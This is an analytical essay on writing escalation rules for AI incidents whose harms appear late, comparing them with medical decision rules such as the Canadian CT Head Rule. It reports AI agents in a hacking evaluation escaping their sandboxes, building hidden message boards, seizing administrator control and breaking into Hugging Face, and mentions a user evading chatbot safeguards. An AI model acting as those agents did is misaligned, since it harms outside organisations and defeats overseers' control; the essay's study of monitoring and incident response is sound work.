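# Escalation rules for AI incidents whose harms appear late

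## What is an escalation rule, and why do late harms make one hard to write?

An escalation rule is a written test for deciding which observations a responder, the person at an AI company who receives reports of possible trouble, must pass up, to whom, and how fast. The observations come from automated monitors, which scan conversations and the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools), and from complaints by users and outside researchers. The responder has five options: close the matter, log it and look again on a fixed date, investigate it, contain the system or account (for example, by stopping a test run or banning a user), or notify someone outside the company, such as the police. Escalation means passing the observation, within the set time, to someone with the authority to contain the system, notify others or stop the activity.

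Here, a signal is any observation about an AI system in use, or about its user, that might precede harm. Most signals lead to nothing. This makes a signal different from an incident as policy usually defines it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that most policy definitions of an AI incident require that harm has already happened.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out most of the responder's options for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context. They can dismiss it, give it low priority, send it for closer human review or ban the user. A small share of cases gets an in-depth investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The document doesn't describe timed re-review, meaning a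 fixed date for looking again at a case that reviewers have set aside. Timed re-review would matter most for ambiguous signals, because patterns take time to form and, as OpenAI notes, a pattern across conversations may seem harmful even when a single message does not.

Harm delay is the time between the first observable signal and the harm. The intervention window is the part of that delay in which action can still prevent or reduce the harm, and it can be much shorter than the full delay. If a user makes threats in a chat in June and attacks someone in December, the harm delay is six months. But the company's tools may stop being useful the day the user last logs in, and after that only someone outside the company can act.

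### Four kinds of delay

In the simplest case, a person uses an AI system and later causes harm away from it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes among its test cases a ChatGPT user whose violent conversations OpenAI's systems had flagged, and who later carried out the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. The software may have nothing more to record between the last message and the harm.

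An AI agent can also cause serious harm through steps that each look minor. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board. About a month later, on 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same board, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a delay like this, each new act by the agent is another signal, so a second review has more evidence to examine than it would if a user had gone quiet.

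Defects can also lie dormant in something an AI system has written. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) describe how GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, replaced a fixed value in an Intel software library with a named constant that it never defined. A maintainer added the missing definition over three weeks later. Across more than 6,000 code repositories, the researchers identified 484,366 issues that AI assistants had introduced, and 22.7% of the issues they tracked were still present in the latest version of the code. However, 89.3% of all the issues were "code smells", which make a program harder to maintain but need not make it fail.

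Medical notes can also hold dormant defects. AI scribes draft the record of a consultation, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports errors in details that a later doctor would rely on. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites cases in which AI notes left out safety-relevant symptoms or added examination findings that never occurred. A clinician's review at the time of writing can fail to stop such errors. Fortune (2025) described a British practice that appeared not to have dealt properly with an AI tool's factual errors before they entered a patient's record. Patients may notice errors first, and their complaints prompted the research behind Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026).

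Finally, harm can build up across a whole population, with no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of ongoing, low-severity harm a standing condition. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate counts people who show risk factors, so we can't infer from it how many people a chatbot has made worse.

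### Why delay hurts twice

The first difficulty with late harms is that responders must decide whether to escalate before any harm confirms the signal. They have to act on a probability, and a rule that requires proof will trigger action only after the chance to intervene has passed. Gomez and colleagues argue that escalation before harm is justified where the time to intervene is short, where severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and where no single party can see both the risk and its result. The second condition is hard to apply because a responder with an ambiguous signal does not know how likely the harm is.

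One partial solution is an unconditional trigger, a finding that requires escalation whether or not anyone has seen harm. The World Health Organization's regulations, for example, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. This works because smallpox is rare and doctors can confirm it. A dark conversation with a chatbot is neither rare nor easy to interpret, so unconditional triggers can cover only some AI incidents.

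The second problem is that the people who write the rule learn slowly whether it was right. Suppose a company adopts a rule in January for harms that take six months to appear. It cannot properly judge January's decisions until July, and by then it may have replaced the model it wrote the rule for. A doctor who suspects a broken neck, by contrast, can order an X-ray and have an answer during the same visit.

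A company often never learns whether an event caused harm. Gomez and colleagues note that a developer may see the triggering event but not the harm, because the harm happens outside its systems. The people who could assess the harm never saw the event. Automated monitors also miss many faults inside a company's own services. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Other high-risk industries have few disasters to learn from, so they also collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing this.

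### How much a flag is worth

Four measures describe how well a rule separates harmful cases from harmless ones. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly harmful. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the rule escalates, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of escalated cases that are harmful, which is what a responder looking at a flag most wants to know.

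The following table uses invented figures for a service with 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them dangerous, and a rule with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Invented example | Truly dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value is 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9%. In general form:

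positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With a base rate this low, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because even one per cent of a very large harmless group is many cases. More than 99 in every 100 flags would be false, and reading every flag at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours.

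The flag raises the chance that an account is dangerous from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol* (Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2007) reports that 0.9% of the alert and stable trauma patients whom Canadian emergency departments treat as at risk of a neck injury have a neck fracture. So even after a rather accurate test, the responder in the invented example knows about as much as an emergency doctor knows before examining one of these patients.

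A better test would help, but at the same sensitivity, its specificity would have to rise to about 99.991% before half the flags were real. Adding a second test is more practical. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, running it on the 10,089 flagged accounts would keep 81 of the dangerous ones and about 100 of the harmless ones, for a predictive value of roughly 45%. However, the two stages together would miss 19 dangerous accounts instead of 10. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a reviewer who reads the same conversation as the automated classifier can easily make the same mistake.

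These results depend on a base rate that a real company would have to guess. If 1,000 of the million accounts were dangerous instead of 100, the same rule would have a predictive value of about 8%. Whether either predictive value justifies a ban or a call to the police depends on the action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting is better than not acting. That threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and missed cases would cause.

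### What medicine offers as a model

Doctors face the same problem and have built tools for it. Stiell and colleagues define a clinical decision rule as a decision-making tool that is derived from original research and combines three or more variables from the patient's history, the examination or simple tests. Their Canadian C-Spine Rule helps emergency doctors decide which injured patients need a neck X-ray. Among the patients whom doctors fully assessed in its validation study, the rule identified 161 of 162 important injuries, but its specificity was only 45.1%. Those figures imply that about 4% of the patients it selected for an X-ray had an important injury. A hospital can accept that many false alarms because an X-ray is cheap and gives a quick answer, but no equivalent test exists for a worrying conversation.

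The method for developing medical decision rules carries over to AI incidents better than any particular rule does. Medical researchers derive a rule from data, validate it on new cases, and then run an impact study to find out whether using it improves results. *Clinical decision rules in primary care* (Heerink, Oudega and colleagues, 2023) favours rules that recommend an action for low-risk patients as well as high-risk ones, because a rule with advice for only one group can leave doctors unsure what to do and even increase testing. An escalation rule that has no instructions for signals below its threshold has the same gap, and reviewing those signals again after a set time is a natural way to fill it.

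No published escalation rule for AI incidents appears to have passed through all those stages. Gomez and colleagues took a step towards testing one by applying an eight-criterion framework to ten incidents. They chose the ten to cover known areas of serious risk, so the exercise cannot show how many ordinary, harmless signals the criteria would also flag.

The comparison with medicine is weakest where people have a reason to hide. Patients rarely try to evade a test, but some AI users try to evade detection. OpenAI counts sophisticated attempts to get past its safeguards among its hard cases, and it tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports a journalist's finding that the shooter learned from the chatbot how to get around its safeguards. Publishing a rule for finding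 fractures doesn't change how fractures look, but a user who learns which phrases draw a flag can stop using them, and the rule's sensitivity then falls without anyone noticing.

Diseases also change more slowly than AI systems. Family doctors use the Oudega rule to rule out deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein, and the rule has barely changed in about 25 years. It still works, though Heerink and colleagues think it is due for an update. An escalation rule for a chatbot is unlikely to last that long, and Sidhu and colleagues say the field has not yet solved how to keep detection up to date as models and threats change.

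Hospitals can also follow up with patients. Stiell and colleagues planned to count the neck injuries that doctors missed on the first visit and the patients who later developed neurological problems. An AI company that closes a signal about a user usually cannot find out what the user did next. Code is a partial exception. Liu and colleagues could follow each defect through to the latest version of a program because repositories keep a history of every change, but they did not trace any harm the defects caused.

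## What warning signs came before two serious AI cases?

Two recent cases are documented well enough to trace from the first warning sign to the harm. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over violent conversations, and in February 2026 that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, about six weeks after staff first noticed agents using a message board that nobody had given them. People at OpenAI saw warning signs before both events and acted on most of them. However, much of the record comes from OpenAI, which wrote nearly all of its part after the harm.

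### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account and passed it to human reviewers. They found that the user had broken the company's usage policies, and OpenAI banned the account. The reviewers also had to decide whether to refer the account to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees had read the conversations and some recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

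The attack happened on 10 February 2026. Vennavally-Rao reports that the 18-year-old shooter killed two family members at home and then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. O'Leary gives only the month of the ban, so the attack could have come anywhere from 225 to 254 days after it.

With a delay that long, the reviewers may have applied the test correctly. An attack seven or eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, and in June there may have been no plan to find. If so, more careful reviewers using the same test would have reached the same answer. A test of imminence identifies people whom the police need to reach today, and a reviewer following it would close the case of someone who might become dangerous by the winter.

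There is a reasonable argument for such a strict test. A police referral exposes a person's private conversations and can bring officers to their home, and most people who write about violence never commit any. O'Leary stresses the privacy of the vast majority who use ChatGPT responsibly. Because dangerous users must be rare, a looser test would refer many more harmless people to the police for each dangerous one. But OpenAI seems to have had few options between banning a user and calling the police, so a case that didn't meet the test for a referral led only to a ban.

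After the ban, the shooter opened a second ChatGPT account, even though OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return. According to O'Leary, the company discovered the account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police. Mark Follman, the journalist who reviewed much of the shooter's chat history, told Vennavally-Rao that OpenAI has not answered whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they did not, the detection system failed, but if a reviewer dismissed a flag, the company missed a second chance to escalate and better detection would not have helped.

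The second account also changes what we know about the intervention window, because OpenAI was probably receiving new evidence through it for much of the harm delay. The user was still exchanging messages with ChatGPT on the day of the attack, but the company hadn't connected this evidence to the person it had banned in June.

### The revised test

In her letter of 26 February 2026, sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary writes that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may never discuss the target, the means and the timing with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She writes that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it found it today.

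When OpenAI set out its policy again in April 2026, it still reserved police referrals for an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but it had changed the evidence a reviewer needs. A reviewer may now infer that violence could be close without having read a plan. It's hard to see how that change alone would prompt a referral eight months before an attack, unless reviewers read "imminent" loosely or treat strong signs of intent as sufficient whatever the date. OpenAI mentions structured criteria for these decisions but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't check whether reviewers do either.

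In autumn 2025 the public version of the rule was still simple. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes a human reviewer who can report a user to the police on finding an imminent threat to others. O'Leary writes that OpenAI brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months" before her letter, which would put the start of that work before the attack. She does not say when the new criteria took effect. If they were in force by January, an account that met the new standard was among the closed cases. She does not mention anyone reviewing old bans under the new criteria.

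Rereading earlier cases would have been a sensible precaution. A company that loosens an escalation rule is admitting that some of its earlier borderline decisions may have been wrong, and it can look those up without any new detection. The number of cases to reread would depend on how many accounts reviewers had banned for violence without a referral, a figure OpenAI doesn't give.

### What 200 referrals can tell us

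On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say how many users or conversations were behind the referrals, which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many referrals it had made in any earlier quarter.

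O'Leary puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, so the count works out to roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. Nobody can say whether that rate is too low. OpenAI has published something like the total of the "flagged" row in the previous section's invented table, but none of the other figures. We would need to know how many of the 200 people were truly dangerous to calculate the positive predictive value. To calculate sensitivity, we would also need the number of dangerous users whom OpenAI did not refer, which the company probably doesn't know.

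Without figures from an earlier quarter, we also can't tell whether the looser criteria increased referrals. Even if referrals had doubled, growth in users or better automated detection could explain the rise.

OpenAI said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports in support. One concerns a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's justice ministry. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his client's side of the conversation. Rijo notes that the man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so he was arrested on about 20 June. The referral must therefore have come before the third quarter began and can't be one of the 200. The other report is about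 a cyberstalking case in Florida.

Even a complete list of outcomes would not show which police visits had prevented an attack. When no attack follows a visit, the visit may have prevented one, or the person may never have intended to attack anyone.

OpenAI may release more data soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that the company will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, though Rijo found no commitment to any particular figures. Constantin also describes a step between a ban and a police referral. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

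### The Hugging Face intrusion

The second case happened entirely within OpenAI's internal training and evaluation and involved no public product. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A smaller number ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but in a test configuration without its usual protections.

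The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them apart from one another and, in many runs, off the internet. But they shared one internal service, Artifactory, from which they could install software packages. On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet from runs in which OpenAI had meant to block it.

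OpenAI writes in its technical report that, at around that time, an internal team observed an agent active on the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. The report doesn't describe what the team concluded or whom it told. On the same day, agents in another research run created a repository on Hugging Face itself, although OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the later attack.

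The next warning sign came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before, but responders did not find evidence of that until July.

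Late on 4 July the volume of agent activity knocked Artifactory offline. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it down, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weakness they had found and built a fresh copy. The repair was prompt and fairly thorough, and as a side effect it wiped the message board. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations.

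OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the July outage. Yet a team at the company had seen agents using the board in late May, and responders had identified it again a week before the outage.

On 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of what followed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have been looking for clues about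 how the test would score them.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not stop the agents. A large share of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attackers had affected its data. The investigation that connected the two incidents began only on 19 July, in response to an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's internal systems, which agents were by then also attacking. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

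The chronology of the intrusion is quite reliable because METR's team read or analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts, although they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The account of the missed signals comes only from OpenAI. METR looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, saw a single transcript from before the service was rebuilt, and had no remit to examine how OpenAI responded. OpenAI's admissions are embarrassing enough to be believable. A more serious problem is that OpenAI does not say what happened after the late-May observation, which was the earliest chance to act.

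### Two ways of closing a signal

The table lists the four points at which staff could have escalated. For Hugging Face, it shows the time until the intrusion began on 11 July.

| Date | What staff saw | How they read it | What they did | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A ChatGPT account with violent conversations | A policy violation, without credible and imminent planning | Banned the account | 225–254 days |
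| About 26 May 2026 | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet | OpenAI hasn't said | OpenAI hasn't said | About 46 days |
| 27 June 2026 | Network scanning by agents that were using the board | No reason to stop the run | Let it continue | 14 days |
| 5 July 2026 | An outage and an administrator-level takeover | A security fault in one service | Repaired the service and restarted tests | 6 days |

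The reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case had a written threshold for telling the police, and the account fell below it. The responders in the Hugging Face case don't seem to have had any comparable test for the models' behaviour. They asked whether the run had to stop and whether the service was secure, which are normal questions for a security team. Apparently nobody on call was responsible for asking whether agents that kept finding ways around their limits were themselves the problem.

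In both cases, OpenAI dealt with what the alert had flagged but didn't stop the source of the trouble from starting again. After OpenAI closed one person's account, the person opened another. In the other case, OpenAI rebuilt a server, and the agents made a new message board on it. A responder who has just banned a user or fixed a fault can easily think the matter is finished, and a second look may be most useful then. In the agents' case, a review just 48 hours after the restart on 7 July would have fallen on 9 July, when the new board was already busy and the intrusion was still two days away.

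A false alarm would have had different consequences in the two cases. Pausing an internal test wastes some computing time and delays some research, but the company can restart the test, whereas a referral to the police can't be taken back. So the responders on 27 June could reasonably have acted on a much weaker suspicion than the reviewers in June 2025.

OpenAI has since moved in this direction for its internal work. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The company is also writing a wider set of severity levels for its models' misbehaviour. The 30-minute rule still applies only if an alert is graded as severe, and the message board of late May may not have been graded that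 way.

OpenAI also argues that better monitoring would have caught the attack. Its systems for scanning a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, were not running on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim calls for caution because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise this type of behaviour during its investigation, with the benefit of knowing what had happened. A monitor could also catch a past incident by flagging many harmless runs along with it, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often its monitors raise false alarms.

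The warning would also have come later than the ones OpenAI already had. Its staff had noticed the agents' behaviour 46 days, 14 days and 6 days before the intrusion. Someone might still have acted on another alert on 9 or 10 July, especially under a rule that forced a pause. But the company's main difficulty in those weeks was passing on what people had already seen.

### How much of this is hindsight?

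Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, after it has happened. Incident reviews are especially prone to it because investigators start from the harm and work backwards. They see only the warning signs that came before harm, because nobody opens an investigation when no harm follows. OpenAI's own wording shows how hard it is to judge early signals afterwards. It wrote in its technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

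To correct for this, we need to know how many similar signals led to nothing. For Tumbler Ridge, that means the number of accounts OpenAI banned for violent content in 2025 without telling the police, and how many of those users later hurt someone. Neither figure appears to be public, and the known facts are consistent with either of two hypothetical cases. If reviewers closed 1,000 accounts as worrying as this one and one of the users became a killer, referring them all would have meant 999 reports to the police about people who were never going to attack anyone. If they closed only five and one of the users became a killer, referring them all looks like an easy choice.

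One piece of evidence isn't affected by hindsight. The employees who wanted to tell the police gave that advice in June 2025, when they could not know what would happen. This suggests that the account stood out from most violent conversations, at least to some of the people who read it. How much weight their advice deserves depends on how often employees made the same recommendation about users who turned out to be harmless, which is also unknown.

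OpenAI's assurance that it would refer the account today is weaker evidence because the company already knew whose account it was. A fairer test would be to mix the June 2025 conversations with those from other banned accounts, hide the outcomes, and give them all to reviewers who had never heard of the case. If the reviewers referred this account and left most of the others alone, that would show the new criteria had some ability to distinguish between accounts. If they referred nearly everything, it would show only that the company had lowered its threshold for referral.

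Several researchers told METR that the models involved had regularly made improvised message boards since at least May, and METR notes that similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. So an agent using one in late May probably seemed much less remarkable then than it does now. A rule that escalated every such board would have been triggered repeatedly, mostly by boards that did no harm to outsiders. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports how many boards were harmless.

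The published totals of bad incidents don't fill the gap either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, including escapes from test environments, invented results and actions against users' wishes. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing before release. These reports make it hard to treat the Hugging Face attack as an isolated event. But like the 200 police referrals, they are counts without a denominator, so a responder can't use them to judge how worried to be about the next odd message.

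Hindsight affects how we judge all three signals, but it affects the late-May observation most. The takeover that responders found on 5 July was serious whatever came next, and they treated it as serious. Their focus on the server looks too narrow only in hindsight. The 27 June alert is harder to judge. Responders had correctly worked out that agents were talking to each other and moving through the network, but this was a test of hacking ability, in which agents are supposed to probe and attack software. On-call staff may have seen plenty of alarming activity that was normal for the test.

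OpenAI's later analysis points to some features that might separate the dangerous boards from the ordinary ones. When the company reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly flat, while the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply. Grading incidents by severity might have revealed a trend that counting them alone would have missed.

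Task difficulty was another clue. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The company could have known which tasks these were before the attack, so this finding is more useful than most from a post-mortem. We can infer from it which agents were likely to join the board, but joining the board is not the same as attacking another company.

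The signals also came one after another. Message boards and scanning alerts may each have been common, but it was surely rarer for a message board, forbidden internet access, network scanning and a takeover to turn up around the same service within six weeks. A shared log would have shown the earlier observations to the people who dealt with the outage, and they could have seen the connection without any new monitoring. But we can't tell from one disaster how much each of those findings should count, or whether another combination would have predicted it better.

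## How do medical researchers derive a decision rule?

Medical researchers follow many patients with the same complaint to find out how much each finding should count. They record the same findings for everyone, wait to see who comes to harm, and look for a small set of findings that separates those patients from the rest. They call this stage derivation. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* (Hess, Wells and colleagues, 2008) lists nine standards for building a rule, only one of which concerns the choice of mathematical technique. Several of the others are about collecting the data fairly.

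The Canadian CT Head Rule shows how medical researchers derive a decision rule. It helps emergency doctors decide which patients with a minor head injury need a CT scan, a detailed X-ray image of the brain. In *The Canadian CT Head Rule for patients with minor head injury*, Stiell, Wells and colleagues (2001) derived the rule from data on 3,121 adults at ten Canadian hospitals. We can only infer how each step would apply to AI incidents.

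### Choosing the decision and the cases

A rule is most useful where a decision is difficult, where doctors often get it wrong and where mistakes have serious consequences, according to Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*. Minor head injuries are a good candidate. Most patients recover after a period of observation, but a few deteriorate and need surgery for bleeding inside the skull. Before the rule existed, some Canadian hospitals scanned 16.2% of these patients and others 70.4%, as Jin and Bullard (2002) report in *Which emergency department patients with minor head injuries require computed tomography?*

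The same disagreement may exist at OpenAI, where employees differed over whether to report the Tumbler Ridge user to the police. A company could measure how much its reviewers disagree by giving several of them the same 50 old cases and comparing their decisions.

Researchers must also say which patients the rule covers. The Canadian team enrolled people aged 16 or over who had lost consciousness, lost some memory or become disoriented after a blow to the head in the previous 24 hours. Patients had to score 13 to 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness on which 15 is normal. The team left out patients with an obvious penetrating skull injury, because doctors would scan them even without a rule.

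Including obvious cases can make a decision rule less useful. *Risk stratification of adult emergency department syncope patients* (Thiruganasambandamoorthy, Stiell and colleagues, 2014) reviewed earlier rules for people who had fainted. All the studies had included patients whose serious condition was found in the emergency department, which biased the rules towards patients whom doctors would have caught anyway. For the same reason, an AI team should leave a user who announces an attack for tomorrow out of the cases it uses to derive a rule, and an unconditional trigger can deal with that user instead.

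These entry criteria also raise the base rate. About 8% of the patients in the Canadian study had an important brain injury, compared with 1 dangerous account in 10,000 in the invented example earlier. An AI rule would therefore work better if it started from signals a monitor has already flagged rather than from every account on the service.

### What counts as one case?

In medicine, one case is nearly always one patient. An AI team has to choose what counts as a case, and each option has a drawback.

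| Unit | Decision it suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Blocking a reply | A worrying pattern may appear only across many messages |
| Account | A ban or a police referral | One person can open several accounts |
| Agent run | Stopping a test | Runs can influence one another |
| Deployment | Changing or withdrawing a model | A company has few deployments to compare |

The most practical unit is usually the one the responder can act on. The choice of unit also affects how much evidence a team thinks it has. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they shared a message board and copied from one another, so a team that counted 700 harmful runs would be counting one event hundreds of times. Similarly, a thousand messages from one violent user are evidence about only one person.

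### Defining the harm and following it up

The Canadian team's main outcome was the need for neurological intervention within seven days, meaning death from the head injury or a procedure such as opening the skull. Its second outcome was a brain injury on the scan that would normally require admission to hospital. Some abnormalities on a scan are too small to matter, so the team asked 129 neurosurgeons, neuroradiologists and emergency doctors which ones should count. An earlier American study had counted every abnormal scan as equally important, which Jin and Bullard regard as a weakness.

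Doctors scanned only 67% of the patients, at their own discretion. A nurse telephoned the other 1,043 after 14 days. The team counted these patients as free of important injury only if they had at most a mild headache, had no seizures and no trouble with memory, concentration or movement, had passed a short mental test, and had returned to normal activities. Anyone who did not meet all these criteria had to come back for an examination and a scan.

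The team could not reach another 363 eligible patients who had gone home without a scan, so it excluded them from the analysis. That is more than eight times the 44 patients who needed an intervention. If four of the excluded patients had needed one and the rule had missed them, its sensitivity would have been 92% instead of 100%. Cowley and colleagues warn that people with missing data are rarely a random sample of the whole, and this is probably also true of users who disappear after a ban.

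For AI incidents, a team would have to write down the outcome and the follow-up period before looking at any cases. For accounts, the outcome might be serious violence by the user within 12 months of the signal. With a six-month period, the team would have recorded the Tumbler Ridge shooter as harmless, because the attack came at least 225 days after the ban. For agent runs, the outcome might be unauthorised access to another organisation's systems within 60 days. Thirty days would have been too short for the message board of late May, since the Hugging Face intrusion began about 46 days later. But a longer period delays the rule and increases the risk of counting harm unrelated to the signal.

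A ban or a police referral would be a poor choice of outcome, even though either would be much easier to count than violence. Reviewers base bans and referrals on the same findings the rule would use, so the rule would end up predicting what reviewers do. Cowley and colleagues call this circular reasoning "incorporation bias".

Researchers need several sources to find out what happened to their patients. For the fainting study, Thiruganasambandamoorthy and colleagues planned to search hospital records, telephone patients after 30 days and check coroners' records for those they couldn't reach. An AI company can't telephone every user it has banned, but it could search news and court reports for the users whose names it knows. That search would find some killings but miss most lesser harms.

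### Recording findings without knowing the outcome

The Canadian doctors recorded their findings on a standard list before the scan, and the specialists who read the scans did not know those findings. This separation matters because a doctor who has seen a bleed on the scan may remember the patient as more confused than they were. Jin and Bullard give the number of candidate findings as 22 in one place and 24 in another.

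AI teams have an advantage here because logs preserve much of what the user or agent did at the time. Someone could prepare old cases by cutting each log off at the date of the signal, removing names, and mixing harmful cases with harmless ones. Coders who don't know the outcomes and couldn't recognise the famous cases would then mark each finding as present or absent.

However, a log can contain facts that nobody had noticed when responders made their decision. For example, the responders who handled the 27 June alert at OpenAI did not yet know that agents had administrator control of the package service. If coders marked "administrator control" as present that day, the resulting rule would depend on information responders did not have. Coders should work from what the responder could have seen within the time allowed for the decision.

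### Do two observers agree?

A finding is of little use if one doctor sees it and the next doesn't. Researchers test this by having a second doctor examine some of the same patients without seeing the first doctor's notes. They then calculate kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers read 100 conversations and mark whether the user names a specific target. Each says yes to ten, but both say yes to only five of the same conversations. They also agree that 85 conversations contain no target, so they agree on 90% overall. Two people who each said yes to a random tenth of the conversations would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

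Hess and colleagues set the minimum at 0.6, and the Canadian team kept only findings above that figure. The two reviewers in this example would have to define a specific target more clearly or drop the finding. If a company used a language model to code its logs, it could check the model against human coders in the same way.

### Combining the findings

The Canadian team kept the findings that were both reliable and strongly associated with the outcomes, then looked for the best combination. One of the two common ways to do this is recursive partitioning, in which software tries each finding and splits the patients by the one that best separates the harmed from the unharmed. It then splits each new group the same way, producing a tree of yes-or-no questions. Researchers used this method to derive the Ottawa Ankle Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs an ankle X-ray.

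Logistic regression gives each finding a weight and turns the total into a probability. In a rule for nausea after surgery that Cowley and colleagues reproduce, being female adds 1.27 to the total, which multiplies the odds of nausea by about 3.6. A history of motion sickness or of nausea after surgery adds 0.65, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. The method estimates the weights together, so two findings that largely overlap aren't counted twice. This would matter for AI agents, because forbidden internet access and network scanning may often be parts of the same behaviour.

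A decision tree would be easier for an on-call responder to follow at night, but a probability is more useful to someone who has to weigh the risk against the downsides of acting.

The finished Canadian rule recommends a scan for a patient with any one of seven criteria. Five of them mark a high risk of needing neurological intervention:

- a Glasgow Coma Scale score still below 15 two hours after the injury
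- a suspected open or depressed skull fracture
- any sign of a fracture at the base of the skull
- two or more episodes of vomiting
- age 65 or over

The other two mark a medium risk, of a brain injury that would show on a scan:

- loss of memory for more than 30 minutes before the impact
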